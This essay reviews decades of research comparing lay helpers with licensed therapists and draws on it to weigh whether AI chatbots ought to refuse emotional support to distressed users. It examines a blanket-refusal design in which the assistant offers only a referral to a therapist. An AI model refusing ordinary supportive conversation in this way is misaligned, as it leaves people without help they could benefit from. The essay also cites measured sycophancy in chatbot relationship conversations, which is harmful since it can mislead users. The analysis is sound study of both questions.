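# What Lay Helper Outcome Research Implies for AI Emotional Support

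## Lay helpers, clinicians and the case for refusing emotional support

Since the 1970s, psychologists have compared people helped by volunteers, peers or briefly trained counsellors with people helped by licensed clinicians. Researchers have also monitored crisis lines to record what the workers say and how callers fare. This research is now relevant to how general-purpose assistants should respond to users in distress. These assistants are chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that were not built as mental health treatments.

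Suppose a person writes to an AI assistant late at night that their relationship ended on Sunday and they have hardly slept since. The assistant could reply in two sentences that it cannot help with emotional problems and that the person should contact a licensed therapist. Or it could acknowledge the loss and ask what the nights are like and whether the person feels safe. It could then suggest a few things that make sleep easier, such as getting up at the same time each day, and ask if there is a friend they could see tomorrow. It could also suggest seeing a doctor if the sleeplessness lasts for weeks.

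Many people now send messages of this kind. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. One in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. The share was one in five among chatbot users, and also one in five among adults under 30. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) asked 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had ever gone to a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. In November 2025, 19.2% had, or about 8.2 million people nationally. Their survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%.

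Other estimates are higher. Newsday reported a poll by Elon University and The Washington Post in which 27% of Americans brought personal, emotional or social queries to chatbots, though that category included entertainment and romantic chat. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI used it for mental health support, as did almost half of users with severe psychological distress. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the variation to sampling and to how each survey defines support. Pew's 10% is probably the safest single figure for adults, since it comes from a national sample and a narrow question.

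### Helpers and kinds of help

A lay helper is a person without graduate mental health training who gives emotional or psychological help. Researchers used to call lay helpers "paraprofessionals" and now tend to call them "nonspecialists" or "lay counsellors". In an older literature review, Livingstone also lists "subprofessionals" and "auxiliary helpers". A professional is a helper with a graduate degree or licence in psychology, psychiatry, social work or counselling.

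Studies have drawn the line between lay helpers and clinicians in different places. In a 1979 review that became a landmark in the dispute over training, Durlak classed all therapists without traditional graduate training in psychotherapy as paraprofessionals. These were often college students, according to *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*. *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)* describes a recent trial of treatment for depression and anxiety around childbirth in which the nonspecialists were nurses and midwives, supervised throughout by an expert. Midwives have years of clinical experience with frightened patients that undergraduate volunteers lack, so a good result for midwives is rather weak evidence about undergraduates and weaker evidence about software.

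A helper's scope of practice is the set of tasks they may carry out, given their training, supervision and the law. For example, a crisis line volunteer may listen to callers but not diagnose them. An assistant that talks with someone about a breakup but won't advise them on changing a dose of antidepressants is also observing a scope of practice. This differs from a blanket refusal, under which an assistant declines to discuss a person's distress and offers only a referral.

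Four activities tend to run together in this debate:

- Emotional support means listening, acknowledging what someone feels and keeping them company in it. It need not include any advice.
- Guidance means helping someone decide what to do. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) defines it by questions such as "Should I…?" and found it in roughly 6% of a sample of about 639,000 conversations. Relationships were the subject in 12% of those.
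- Psychotherapy is planned treatment, with an assessment, a method, usually repeated sessions, and a practitioner who answers for the result.
- Crisis intervention is short-term action when someone may be in immediate danger: finding out how great the danger is, reducing it and bringing in emergency help where necessary.

The person who wrote about the breakup is asking for support and perhaps some guidance. They would need crisis intervention if they went on to mention suicide. Legislators have mostly aimed at psychotherapy, while a blanket refusal also covers support, guidance and crisis intervention. *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that a California senator, in one of several state efforts on AI therapy, wants AI to support clinicians but not to practise psychotherapy.

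### Three claims behind a blanket refusal

Some institutions come close to recommending that AI refuse emotional support. Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* advises against using AI for emotional support in the same sentence as diagnosis, treatment and crisis services. The American Psychological Association (APA) takes the narrower position that AI is not a safe or effective replacement for a qualified provider. Its 2026 guide, as summarised in eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, accepts using chatbots to organise thoughts, explore evidence-based coping strategies and prepare for appointments. It is consistent to hold that a chatbot cannot replace a therapist but may still respond to someone who cannot sleep.

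Justifying a blanket refusal requires at least one further claim: that only licensed people help, that unlicensed help does harm, or that refusing moves the person to better help. These claims are logically independent, and different evidence bears on each.

Outcome studies can test the claim that only licensed people can help. If people who see a lay helper end up better off than similar people left on a waiting list, the claim is false, even if professionals do better still. Comparing lay helpers with professionals shows how much a licence adds, but it isn't enough on its own, because the two groups can come out equal when neither kind of help worked. *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy*, a review in the journal Psychological Science, draws on both comparisons. A favourable result would show that a person can help without a licence, but would leave open whether the helper has to be human.

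Average outcomes can hide harm. Suppose ten people see a helper, and eight gain 5 points on a wellbeing scale while two lose 5. The average gain of 3 points looks like success, but a fifth of the group is worse off. To detect harm, studies need to count the people who got worse, record adverse events, and monitor what helpers actually said.

Much of what people cite on harm from chatbots is opinion. In an APA survey, 97% of psychologists said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, and 89% that they may inadvertently encourage self-harm. Only 6.3% of the practitioners whom the association invited took part, epocrates noted, and the questions concerned what may happen, so the survey doesn't measure how often harm occurs. The public is also more likely to see harm than help. In a Pew survey of June 2026, covered in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans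 skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 36% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, against 17% who said they do more to help. Expert worry is a reason to measure harm. Anthropic's study went further than opinion by assessing chatbot behaviour. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 25% of relationship conversations, against 9% of guidance conversations overall. It is easy to see how sycophancy could harm users, but the study did not follow them to see whether it did.

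One argument for refusing emotional support is that it moves people to better help. The natural test would be to randomly assign people to a refusal or a supportive answer, then ask some weeks later whom they had talked to. Transcripts cannot settle the question because they don't show what people do after a refusal. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, but could not tell whom they would have asked instead of Claude.

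In *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, Verasight asked 353 people who had used AI for emotional support what they would do without it. Of these, 74% said they would have someone else to talk to. For 53% of respondents this was friends and family, and for 22% it was a mental health professional they already saw routinely. Another 17% had nobody. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that a refusal would send most people to lay helpers rather than clinicians.

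Cost and secrecy also make it harder for users to see a clinician. Among recent users of AI for health information of any kind, 14% said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit and 27% did not want to, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026). In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3% of the young people who had taken mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one. Yet young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had nearly twice the odds of using chatbots this way, so some users already have the clinician a chatbot would refer them to if it refused to help.

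Suppose, with invented figures, that a supportive answer adds 3 points to a person's wellbeing, professional help adds 5, and getting neither adds nothing. Refusing emotional support to 100 people then does more good than providing it only if refusal leads more than 60 of them to see a professional. If supportive answers would lead 20 of the 100 to see a professional, and those 20 gain 5 points instead of 3, the threshold rises to 68. But if supportive answers do harm on average, refusing is better even if nobody sees a professional. The case for refusing therefore depends heavily on the size of these benefits and harms, and reading the studies that estimate them takes a few statistical ideas.

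### Reading the outcome studies

Studies of helpers use dozens of questionnaires. To compare them, researchers compute an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Suppose people who saw helper A average 53.4 on a wellbeing scale, people who saw helper B average 50, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is (53.4 − 50) / 10 = 0.34. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, warns that one has to state which average was subtracted from which. This matters here because a positive number may favour lay helpers in one review and professionals in the next.

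If scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, an effect size of 0.34 means that the average person in group A scores higher than about 63% of group B, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. This is a modest advantage, and the groups overlap heavily. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from group A would score higher about 60% of the time. These percentages can mislead when scores are far from normally distributed.

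By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Coe reports the objection that these labels mean little without considering costs and alternatives. A small benefit may be worth having if the support is free and available at two in the morning.

The estimate also has a margin of error, and the literature on helpers most often goes wrong in interpreting it. For groups of size n₁ and n₂ and an effect size d, the standard error is approximately √[(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))]. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. With 20 people in each group and an effect size of 0.34, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.96. Because it includes zero, the researchers report "no significant difference". With 200 people in each group, the interval runs from 0.14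 to 0.54, so the difference is significant, although its estimated size is the same.

A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not prove equality. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the sample size calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference its investigators considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points.

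*Through the looking glass* points out that showing exact equivalence would take an infinite sample, so more data alone will not prove equality either. A noninferiority trial instead tests whether one option is worse than another by less than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. Suppose they decide that lay helpers may fall short of professionals by at most 2.5 points on the wellbeing scale, an effect size of 0.25, and the lay group averages half a point lower. With 20 people in each group, the confidence interval for the shortfall runs from −5.7 to 6.7 points. The trial is inconclusive because the interval includes shortfalls larger than 2.5. With 300 in each group, the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1. All of it lies below the margin, so the researchers may call the lay helpers noninferior.

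Whether an option passes depends on the margin, and no formula sets it. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (Axelsson, 2025) describes several ways to choose one. Researchers can start from the smallest difference that patients would notice or care about, which for questionnaires is typically between 0.25 and 0.50 standard deviations. They can also check the margin against the established treatment's benefit over no treatment or a placebo. To keep a nearly useless option from passing, a common guideline caps the margin at half of a cautious estimate of that benefit (the low end of its confidence interval). If that estimate is 5 points, the margin can be at most 2.5.

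Two of Axelsson's warnings apply especially to research on helpers. The first is that poor delivery makes results more similar, so if the professionals in a trial are careless or half the clients drop out, the groups will look alike whatever the true difference. The second is that most such trials have no untreated group, so the evidence that either option works comes from earlier studies.

A third warning is that small gaps can add up across a chain of comparisons, such as the argument from clinicians to lay helpers to AI assistants. Suppose one trial finds lay helpers 0.2 standard deviations behind professionals, and another finds a chatbot 0.2 behind lay helpers. Given large enough samples, both results could pass a margin of 0.25, but the chatbot would be 0.4 behind the professionals, which is outside the margin.

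## Comparing lay helpers with professionals, 1979 to 1995

In 1979 Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley, psychologists at Vanderbilt University, published a small experiment testing whether therapists help people through professional technique or through the kind of relationship that any warm and sensible person could offer. If technique matters, therapists should do better than kind people who lack it, and Strupp and Hadley expected that they would.

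### Therapists and professors at Vanderbilt

*The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence* (Fiorentino Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which highly experienced therapists treated 15 distressed male college students, and college professors with no training in therapy treated a comparable group. The researchers chose professors whose peers had nominated them for their warmth and who were known to be trustworthy and interested in students. The students had general difficulties getting on with other people, and they met their helper twice a week for three to four months. The professors could talk with them in whatever way they thought would help. Two control groups provided a baseline.

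Students in both treated groups improved significantly, and more than students in the control groups. Strupp and Hadley found no significant difference in outcome between students who saw a therapist and those who saw a professor. They attributed the improvement to "nonspecific factors inherent in any benign human relationship".

This experiment is more informative than most of the other comparisons because it had control groups. Students who saw professors did as well as those who saw therapists, and better than the controls, so the tie can't simply mean that neither kind of help worked. This is direct evidence against the claim that only licensed people can help, at least for students with moderate problems and carefully chosen helpers.

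The experiment is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of helper are equally good. With 15 students in each group, an observed difference of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.7 to 0.7 standard deviations. The therapists could have been a good deal better or worse than the professors without the study detecting it. If therapists had an advantage of half a standard deviation, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four.

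Strupp went back to the experiment in 1998 because he thought the group results had misled people. As Fiorentino Polipo and colleagues recount, he regretted not having matched the therapists and the professors on interpersonal skill in advance. The original study rested on the untested assumption that warm professors would be as skilled with people as the therapists were. Strupp also pointed out that the therapists had years of clinical experience as well as formal training, so the design could not separate the effects of the two. The professors were experienced too, having dealt with college students almost every day for many years.

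A professor whom troubled students already trust has long informal experience with exactly the kind of student the study asked professors to help. The experiment compared selected, experienced people without a licence to experienced people with one, so it is weak evidence about new volunteers.

Two later studies followed the same plan. In one, Burlingame and Barlow compared experienced therapists with professors who led therapy groups instead of seeing students individually. They chose professors who had never been in therapy and whom students already approached for personal advice. They again found no significant difference in outcomes.

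Anderson and colleagues then measured helpers' interpersonal skill before treatment began, which Strupp wished he had done. They screened 56 doctoral students with a questionnaire and a performance task, in which students watched clips of difficult moments in therapy and responded as the therapist would. They chose 23 with high or low scores as helpers. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and 12 came from fields such as biology and had no clinical training. Each client had seven weekly sessions. Clients improved more than people on a waiting list, and how much they improved depended on the helper's interpersonal skill, not on whether the helper was in clinical training.

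The clinical students had completed only two years of their doctorates, and Fiorentino Polipo and colleagues warn that studies of this kind are too small to detect small or medium effects. Still, the three studies are fairly consistent. They suggest that choosing helpers carefully can make up for a good deal of missing training, though none compared unselected helpers with professionals.

### Durlak's count and the case against it

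Also in 1979, Joseph Durlak reviewed the studies that had compared lay helpers directly with psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. Rhodes reports the results in *Shoulda. Coulda. Woulda*, an essay on what the youth mentoring movement could have learned from Durlak. Lay helpers did significantly better in 12 of the 42 studies, professionals did significantly better in one, and the other 29 had no clear winner.

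Durlak concluded that professionals had not demonstrated better therapeutic skills than lay helpers, and that professional education and experience are not necessary to help effectively. Results showing that lay helpers outperformed a control group would be enough to show the second point, but showing that professionals have no advantage requires precise comparisons. Counting studies is imprecise because it gives a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 200 and ignores how large the differences were.

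The 29 ties are hard to interpret because small studies would produce many ties even if professionals were clearly better. With 20 clients in each group, a study will miss a real gap of half a standard deviation about two times in three.

If lay helpers and professionals were equally effective and each study ran one test at the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 42 studies would report a significant difference by chance, one in each direction. The 12 significant results favouring lay helpers are far too many to be explained this way. Either lay helpers really did better in those studies, or the study design favoured them, for example by giving them easier clients or a better organised programme.

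Durlak leaned towards this second kind of explanation, and thought that careful selection, training and supervision might well account for the results. Many of the lay helpers had some training, in some cases 15 hours or more. He also noticed that lay helpers in some of the studies followed a standardised programme, with the activities laid out in order. Rhodes similarly suggests that the lay helpers may have done well because their work had a clearer structure than much of the professional therapy of the 1970s, and not because they were kinder. By this account, the professionals who designed the programmes deserve part of the credit.

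Fisher and Nietzel answered Durlak the next year in a paper for the Society for Psychotherapy Research, rejecting nearly all of the studies. Stein and Lambert (1984) agreed that most were inconclusive and had serious problems of internal validity, so something other than the helper could have produced the result. Durlak had argued that lay helpers did as well as professionals or better, regardless of the quality of the research design. That supports his conclusion only if the better studies were good enough to settle the question, and Fisher and Nietzel evidently thought they were not.

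Throwing out nearly all of the studies removes most of the evidence that lay helpers are as good as professionals, but it provides no evidence that they are worse. Fisher and Nietzel's objection therefore reopened the question, and defenders of graduate training had no body of results comparable to Durlak's.

Older research on therapist experience compared results across studies. In 1971 Bergin coded 48 studies of psychotherapy by how experienced the therapists were. He reported positive results in 53% of the studies with experienced therapists and clear improvement in only 18% of those with inexperienced ones. But in 1977 Smith and Glass related years of experience to outcome across 375 studies and found practically no correlation. Neither result is easy to trust. Experienced therapists may see different clients from novices, in different clinics, and a comparison across studies can't separate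 the effect of experience from those differences. The range of experience was also narrow, since only about 30% of the therapists in the Smith and Glass data had five or more years of training and experience combined. Because of these problems, later reviewers concentrated on studies that had put lay helpers and professionals in the same setting.

### How repeated measures can create an advantage

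In 1984 Hattie, Sharpley and Rogers replaced Durlak's count with a meta-analysis, which converts each result to an effect size and averages them. They concluded that lay helpers did better than professionals. Rhodes quotes their finding that the average person who saw a lay helper ended up better off than 63% of those who saw a professional. This corresponds to an effect size of about 0.33, which is modest but surprising because it implies that people would do better to choose lay helpers over professionals.

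In *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist More Effective?*, Berman and Norton (1985) objected to Hattie and colleagues' choice of studies and to their statistics. Berman and Norton removed the problematic studies and reorganised the data so that the statistical tests would be valid. Early meta-analyses often treated several measurements from one study as if they were separate studies, a fault that reorganising the data can correct.

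Suppose ten studies each compare 20 clients of lay helpers with 20 clients of professionals. Nine of the studies use one questionnaire each. Their effect sizes, with positive numbers favouring lay helpers, are −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which average zero. The tenth study uses 21 questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep and self-esteem, and finds an effect size of 0.6 on every one.

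A reviewer who counts each questionnaire separately has 30 effect sizes, 21 of them from the tenth study, and their average is (21 × 0.6) / 30 = 0.42. A reviewer who first averages within each study has ten effect sizes, and their average is 0.6 / 10 = 0.06.

| | Every questionnaire counted | One average per study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of effect sizes | 30 | 10 |
| Average effect size | 0.42 | 0.06 |
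| 95% confidence interval | 0.31 to 0.53 | −0.14 to 0.26 |
| Professionals' clients whom the average lay helper's client outscores | 66% | 52% |

The first analysis seems to show a clear and highly significant advantage for lay helpers, and the second does not. The second is right, because the same 40 people filled in all 21 questionnaires. If the lay helpers in the tenth study happened to get the more resilient clients, that would affect the mood scores, the sleep scores and all the others. Asking the same people more questions measures this chance difference between the groups more precisely, but it doesn't make up for having only 40 people. With 20 in each group, a difference of 0.6 is still compatible with no true difference.

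This error biases the comparison toward whichever group did well in the studies with the most questionnaires. Here that was the lay helpers, but in another set of studies it could have been the professionals.

Berman and Norton selected their own studies, analyzed them validly, and found that professionals and lay helpers were generally equally effective. They also found signs that professionals might be slightly better in brief treatments and with older patients. Because they changed both the selection of studies and the analysis, we can't tell from their result which of the two had produced the earlier advantage for lay helpers.

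Brief treatments may be an exception, perhaps because an untrained helper has less time to get to know the client and recover from mistakes than when help lasts for months. In a single conversation, a professional's ability to spot the main problem quickly could count for more. This is only one possible explanation of a slight difference, but if it's right, the finding of general equality applies less well to short contacts than to the longer treatments that most of these studies examined.

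### An average of zero

Stein and Lambert had meanwhile asked the broader question of whether training and experience make any difference among people who do therapy. Their less experienced groups therefore included graduate students as well as lay helpers. They found about 60 studies and dropped those that did not resemble ordinary therapy, such as studies of snake phobias or of students pretending to be clients. They also required at least three therapists in each group, so that one unusually good or bad therapist could not decide the result.

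In the remaining studies, the gap in experience between the two groups of therapists was smaller than the words "experienced" and "inexperienced" suggest. The more experienced therapists typically had six or seven years of training and practice combined, while the less experienced averaged 1.4 years. Each group usually had about nine therapists, and the median length of treatment was 20 sessions.

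Stein and Lambert generally averaged each study's results into one effect size for each kind of judge (client, therapist and outside observer) to limit repeated measures. This gave 46 effect sizes, about two per study, so they were still not fully independent. A negative effect size means that the more experienced therapists did better. The mean was 0 and the standard deviation was 0.53.

If the 46 results were independent, that spread would put the true average within about 0.15 of zero. But they came from roughly half as many studies, so a margin of around 0.2 is more realistic. Taken at face value, the figures rule out a large average advantage for experience but not a small one.

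The effect sizes probably shouldn't be taken at face value, because about half were exactly 0 and real comparisons almost never come out exactly equal. Many of the zeros presumably came from studies that reported "no significant difference" without giving the scores. Reviewers commonly enter such results as zero, which treats a missing number as proof of equality. If 23 of the 46 results were really −0.2, entering them as zero would move the average from −0.1 to 0. Stein and Lambert themselves thought the zeros were best read as inconclusive or ambiguous.

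Seventeen of the nonzero results were negative, favouring the more experienced therapists, and fewer were positive, which is the opposite of the pattern in Durlak's count. For the overall mean to be zero, the positive results must have been larger on average than the negative ones. Counting the results would therefore suggest that experience helps a little, while averaging the effect sizes would suggest that it has no effect. Either conclusion could easily change, because so few of the results were informative.

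Stein and Lambert also looked for features of the studies that might explain why their results differed. They found that lay helpers tended to do worse than graduate students with a year or two of supervised practice, but better than recently qualified psychologists and psychiatrists. It would be strange if a couple of years of training made someone better than a lay helper and a completed degree then made them worse.

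A more plausible explanation is that the two sets of studies used different treatments and measures. Those with graduate students more often tested specific techniques, such as behavioural ones, while those with qualified clinicians tended to involve unspecified "counselling" and to rely on broad, less reliable ratings of how the client was doing. If this is the reason, training helps when there is a definite technique to carry out and a definite result to measure. Training may matter less when the task is to be good company to someone who is having a hard time, or it may matter there too but the measures were too crude to detect it. We can't tell which from these studies.

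There is some evidence that even technique does not always require a degree. In a separate review, Stein and Holden looked at college undergraduates and other minimally trained people who delivered behavioural treatments for well-defined problems. The helpers' clients improved about as much as clients in the general literature on behaviour therapy, where therapists tend to be more experienced. This comparison across studies has the usual weaknesses, but the clients in the two sets of studies were similar.

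Stein and Lambert called the evidence for the assumed link between experience and outcome "surprisingly meager", which is perhaps the fairest description of the evidence in the mid-1980s. Graduate programmes, licensing boards and insurers all relied on a belief that researchers had tested many times without confirming it.

### The challenge to the profession and two verdicts in 1995

In 1994 the psychologists Andrew Christensen and Neil Jacobson argued in *Who (or What) Can Do Psychotherapy* that researchers were focusing on the wrong comparison. Most trials compared one professional therapy with another. Christensen and Jacobson wanted trials that compared professional therapy with help from non-professionals, which is cheaper and could reach many more people. The title includes "what" because they were also interested in self-help groups and materials that people work through by themselves,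 both of which had shown positive effects.

That widened the dispute. Durlak's critics had been defending the value of a degree, and now they also had to explain what a therapist adds beyond a good workbook. Workbooks still involve professional influence, since someone with expertise usually wrote them. But a positive effect from written materials shows that some people can improve without a helper in the room.

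In a new meta-analysis, *Graduate Training in Psychotherapy*, Stein and Lambert (1995) took a more favourable view of training than they had in 1984. They found modest effect sizes in favour of therapists with more training across several sources of outcome data. In many outpatient settings, these therapists also had fewer clients drop out.

This is the best evidence from the period that training helps, and it comes from researchers who had earlier reported an average effect of zero. But the analysis compared therapists at various levels of training, including trainees with qualified staff, and not only lay helpers with professionals. The studies also compared groups of therapists at a single point in time, and people who differ in training also differ in age, caseload and much else. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues report in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* that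 more recent studies of this kind have generally failed to find better outcomes for more experienced clinicians.

Faust and Zlotnick took the opposite view the same year in *Another dodo bird verdict?* (1995). (Psychotherapy researchers speak of a "dodo bird verdict" when everything they compare works equally well, after the bird in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* that declares everyone a winner.) Many professionals believed that weak methods had made lay helpers look better than they were. Faust and Zlotnick examined the main criticisms and found no support for the idea that the weaknesses had systematically biased the results against professionals. They therefore considered the finding that formal training does not predict successful therapy to be sound.

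Their argument deals well with the suspicion that someone had biased the studies, but it is less clear that it deals with imprecision. An unreliable questionnaire makes any real difference look smaller, even though it favours neither side. If half of the variation in scores is measurement error, a true gap of 0.30 will appear as about 0.21. Vague treatments and small samples also make a real gap harder to detect. Unbiased studies could therefore still miss a modest advantage for professionals.

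The two verdicts of 1995 are not as far apart as they sound. One pair of reviewers thought that the advantage of training was modest, and the other thought that it wasn't there. Neither claimed that it was large. (These reviews mainly concern adults; in studies of children and adolescents, Weisz, Weiss and colleagues (1995), in *Effects of Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents Revisited*, found larger overall effects for lay helpers than for professionals.)

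Even a modest advantage from training matters to someone who can choose between the two kinds of help, but it matters less when deciding whether to withhold lay help. In the earlier invented example, where support added 3 points and professional help 5, refusing support to 100 people did more good than harm only if more than 60 of them saw a professional. If support added 4 points, the figure would be 80, and it would approach 100 as the advantage of training shrank. This reasoning assumes that lay help has a real benefit, which most of the studies comparing the two kinds of helper did not check.

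### Missing controls, supervision and allegiance

Almost none of the studies in the 1984 review had an untreated control group, so similar outcomes for lay helpers and professionals could simply mean that both groups of clients recovered with time. Evidence that lay helpers benefit clients at all has to come from other studies, such as the Vanderbilt experiment. Christensen and Jacobson concluded that lay therapists usually do better than control conditions.

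The studies were also weak in how they assigned clients to therapists. Most used rotation instead of proper randomisation, and in some, therapists took on new clients as they came. Staff who run a rota can steer difficult cases towards experienced colleagues, perhaps without noticing, which would make professionals look less effective than they are.

It is also often unclear what the lay helpers did on their own. Stein and Lambert considered supervision a confounding variable throughout the literature, because it may well improve novices' work and studies rarely accounted for it. If an undergraduate discusses each case with a psychologist every week, the client also gets some of the psychologist's judgement. Equal outcomes would then show that a supervised team can match a professional, but not that an undergraduate can do so alone.

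Karlsruher (1976), a study that Durlak cited, examined the effect of supervision directly. College students helped primary school children who were adjusting badly. According to Rhodes, students without supervision were ineffective, while carefully supervised students did as well as trained professionals. One study of schoolchildren is limited evidence, but if the pattern is general, much of the benefit that people tend to credit to lay helpers' natural warmth comes from supervision. Later trials of lay counsellors have mostly made supervision an explicit part of the treatment, and some have tested that treatment against professional care with a noninferiority margin.

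Allegiance, a researcher's prior attachment to one of the options in a comparison, may also have influenced the results. Stein and Lambert noticed that investigators who had written in support of lay helpers, or had questioned the importance of experience, tended to find no difference or a difference in favour of the less trained. They suggested that these investigators may have been biased, may have tested newer treatments that worked better, or may have been right that relationships matter more than training.

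Strupp doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers found what they hoped to find. Stein and Lambert counted him among the researchers who stressed relationship factors, yet he and Hadley had predicted that the therapists would do better. Allegiance can also bias researchers in favor of training. Most people who study psychotherapy are professionals with graduate degrees, and many train others for a living, so they have something to lose if training makes no difference.

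The choice of who judged the results raises a similar concern, because a third of the studies relied wholly or partly on therapists' own ratings. About half of all the measures were global judgements of adjustment, outcome or satisfaction. Independent observers' ratings tended to favour the more experienced therapists, while clients' and therapists' ratings did not. The difference was not statistically significant and few studies used observers, so this is only a hint. But it is what one would expect if clients are nearly as grateful to a kind amateur as to an effective clinician.

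### Dropout and severity

Average outcomes leave out the people who stopped coming. Sue, McKinney and Allen reported in 1976 that, among more than 13,000 clients at 17 community mental health centres, those who did not return after their first session were more likely to have seen someone without graduate training. Stein and Lambert listed several smaller studies with similar findings, and judged that the pattern was most likely in outpatient clinics offering traditional psychodynamic therapy, which explores unconscious conflicts.

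This could also affect the outcome comparisons. Suppose that 100 people see lay helpers and 100 see professionals, that everyone who stays gains 5 points, and that everyone who leaves early gains nothing. If 40 people leave the lay helpers and 20 leave the professionals, a study that measures only those who stayed will find the same 5-point gain in both groups. When everyone is counted, the average gain is 3 points for the lay helpers' clients and 4 for the professionals'. In most of the studies that Stein and Lambert reviewed, it was impossible to work out how many people had left.

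The figures from the 17 centres come from ordinary practice, not an experiment, so the clients who saw lay staff may have been less likely to return whoever they saw. Some people also stop coming because one conversation was enough. Nobody knew what share of dropouts were failures, which is why Stein and Lambert considered dropout a controversial measure.

The gap disappeared at college counselling centres, where several studies found that a counsellor's level of training had no apparent bearing on whether a student came back after the first session. These centres were also the most common setting for comparing outcomes, supplying 40% of the studies in the 1984 review. Their results may therefore overstate how well lay helpers compare with professionals at clinics that serve a wider public.

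More recent data suggest that keeping patients in therapy and helping them improve are partly separate skills. In 2016 Goldberg and colleagues analysed the outcomes of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at a large university counselling centre over about 18 years. As therapists gained experience, their patients improved very slightly less, but fewer left after one or two sessions. All the therapists were qualified or in training, so the study concerns the effect of experience rather than of a licence. Still, it makes it easier to believe the older findings that lay helpers and professionals differed little in outcomes but more clearly in dropout.

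The other major qualification is that the typical client had a mild to moderate problem and had sought help voluntarily. Stein and Lambert rated the severity of clients' problems on a five-point scale, and 70% fell at the midpoint. The studies included almost no hospital patients and almost nobody with severe, long-lasting difficulties.

Within this narrow range, experience may have counted for more when clients were more disturbed. In an analysis using 17 variables, severity helped to predict which results would favour the experienced therapists. The prediction was right for all but two of the 46 effect sizes, but a formula with that many variables can fit so few results very well by chance. The size of the experience gap between the two groups also helped to predict the results, although its own correlation with effect size was weak (−0.11).

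This evidence is weak, but the conclusion is plausible because someone with severe depression or psychosis may need a helper who can recognise the condition, judge the danger and know what treatments exist. A student who feels lonely or has just been through a breakup resembles the clients in these studies, and the reviews give little reason to think that a selected and supervised lay helper would do much worse than a clinician at helping them. The reviews contain almost no outcome data on lay help for people who have recently been in a psychiatric hospital.

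## Children and adolescents, where training sometimes mattered

Most of the adult studies comparing lay helpers with professionals lacked an untreated group, a problem that reviews of therapy for children largely avoid. *Effectiveness of Psychotherapy With Children and Adolescents* (Weisz, Weiss and colleagues, 1987) reviewed 108 studies of 4- to 18-year-olds that each compared treated children with an untreated or minimally treated group. But it had to compare professionals in some studies with lay helpers in others, and those studies also differed in many other ways.

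The average treated child ended up better adjusted than 79% of untreated children. Weisz and colleagues sorted the therapists into professionals with a master's degree or doctorate, graduate students in training, and lay helpers, who were parents, teachers and others trained to give the particular treatment. Overall, the three groups did not differ significantly in how much they helped, even after adjusting for the children's age, the type of therapy and the type of problem.

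The effect of training did seem to depend on the type of problem. Training made no difference with undercontrolled problems, such as aggression and delinquency. With overcontrolled problems, which are inward ones such as anxiety, depression and withdrawal, the average effect size was 1.03 for professionals, 0.71 for students and 0.53 for lay helpers. This increase with training was statistically significant, but the test of whether training mattered more for one type of problem than for the other narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold.

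Professionals were about equally effective with children of all ages, but students and lay helpers were less effective with older children. Weisz and colleagues suggested that adolescents may be harder to treat and that training may make up for that difficulty.

They also warned against concluding that training is useless where the groups did equally well. In nearly every study, professionals had selected, trained and supervised the less qualified therapists and designed the techniques they used.

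### A second set of 150 studies

Exceptions in a single review are often due to chance, so in 1995 Weisz and colleagues tested these again on 150 studies that neither of the two main earlier reviews had included. This time, lay helpers did significantly better overall than professionals or students, although the difference became marginal after adjusting for the type of therapy or the type of problem. For overcontrolled problems, the order reversed, as the table shows. The percentages are the share of the control group whom the average treated child outscored, assuming normally distributed scores.

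| | Professionals | Students | Lay helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, overcontrolled problems | 1.03 (85%) | 0.71 (76%) | 0.53 (70%) |
| 1995, all problems | 0.55 (71%) | 0.43 (67%) | 0.71 (76%) |
| 1995, undercontrolled problems | 0.49 (69%) | 0.29 (61%) | 0.72 (76%) |
| 1995, overcontrolled problems | 0.86 (81%) | 0.56 (71%) | 0.14 (56%) |
| 1995, adolescents with overcontrolled problems | 1.33 (91%) | 0.78 (78%) | 0.01 (50%) |

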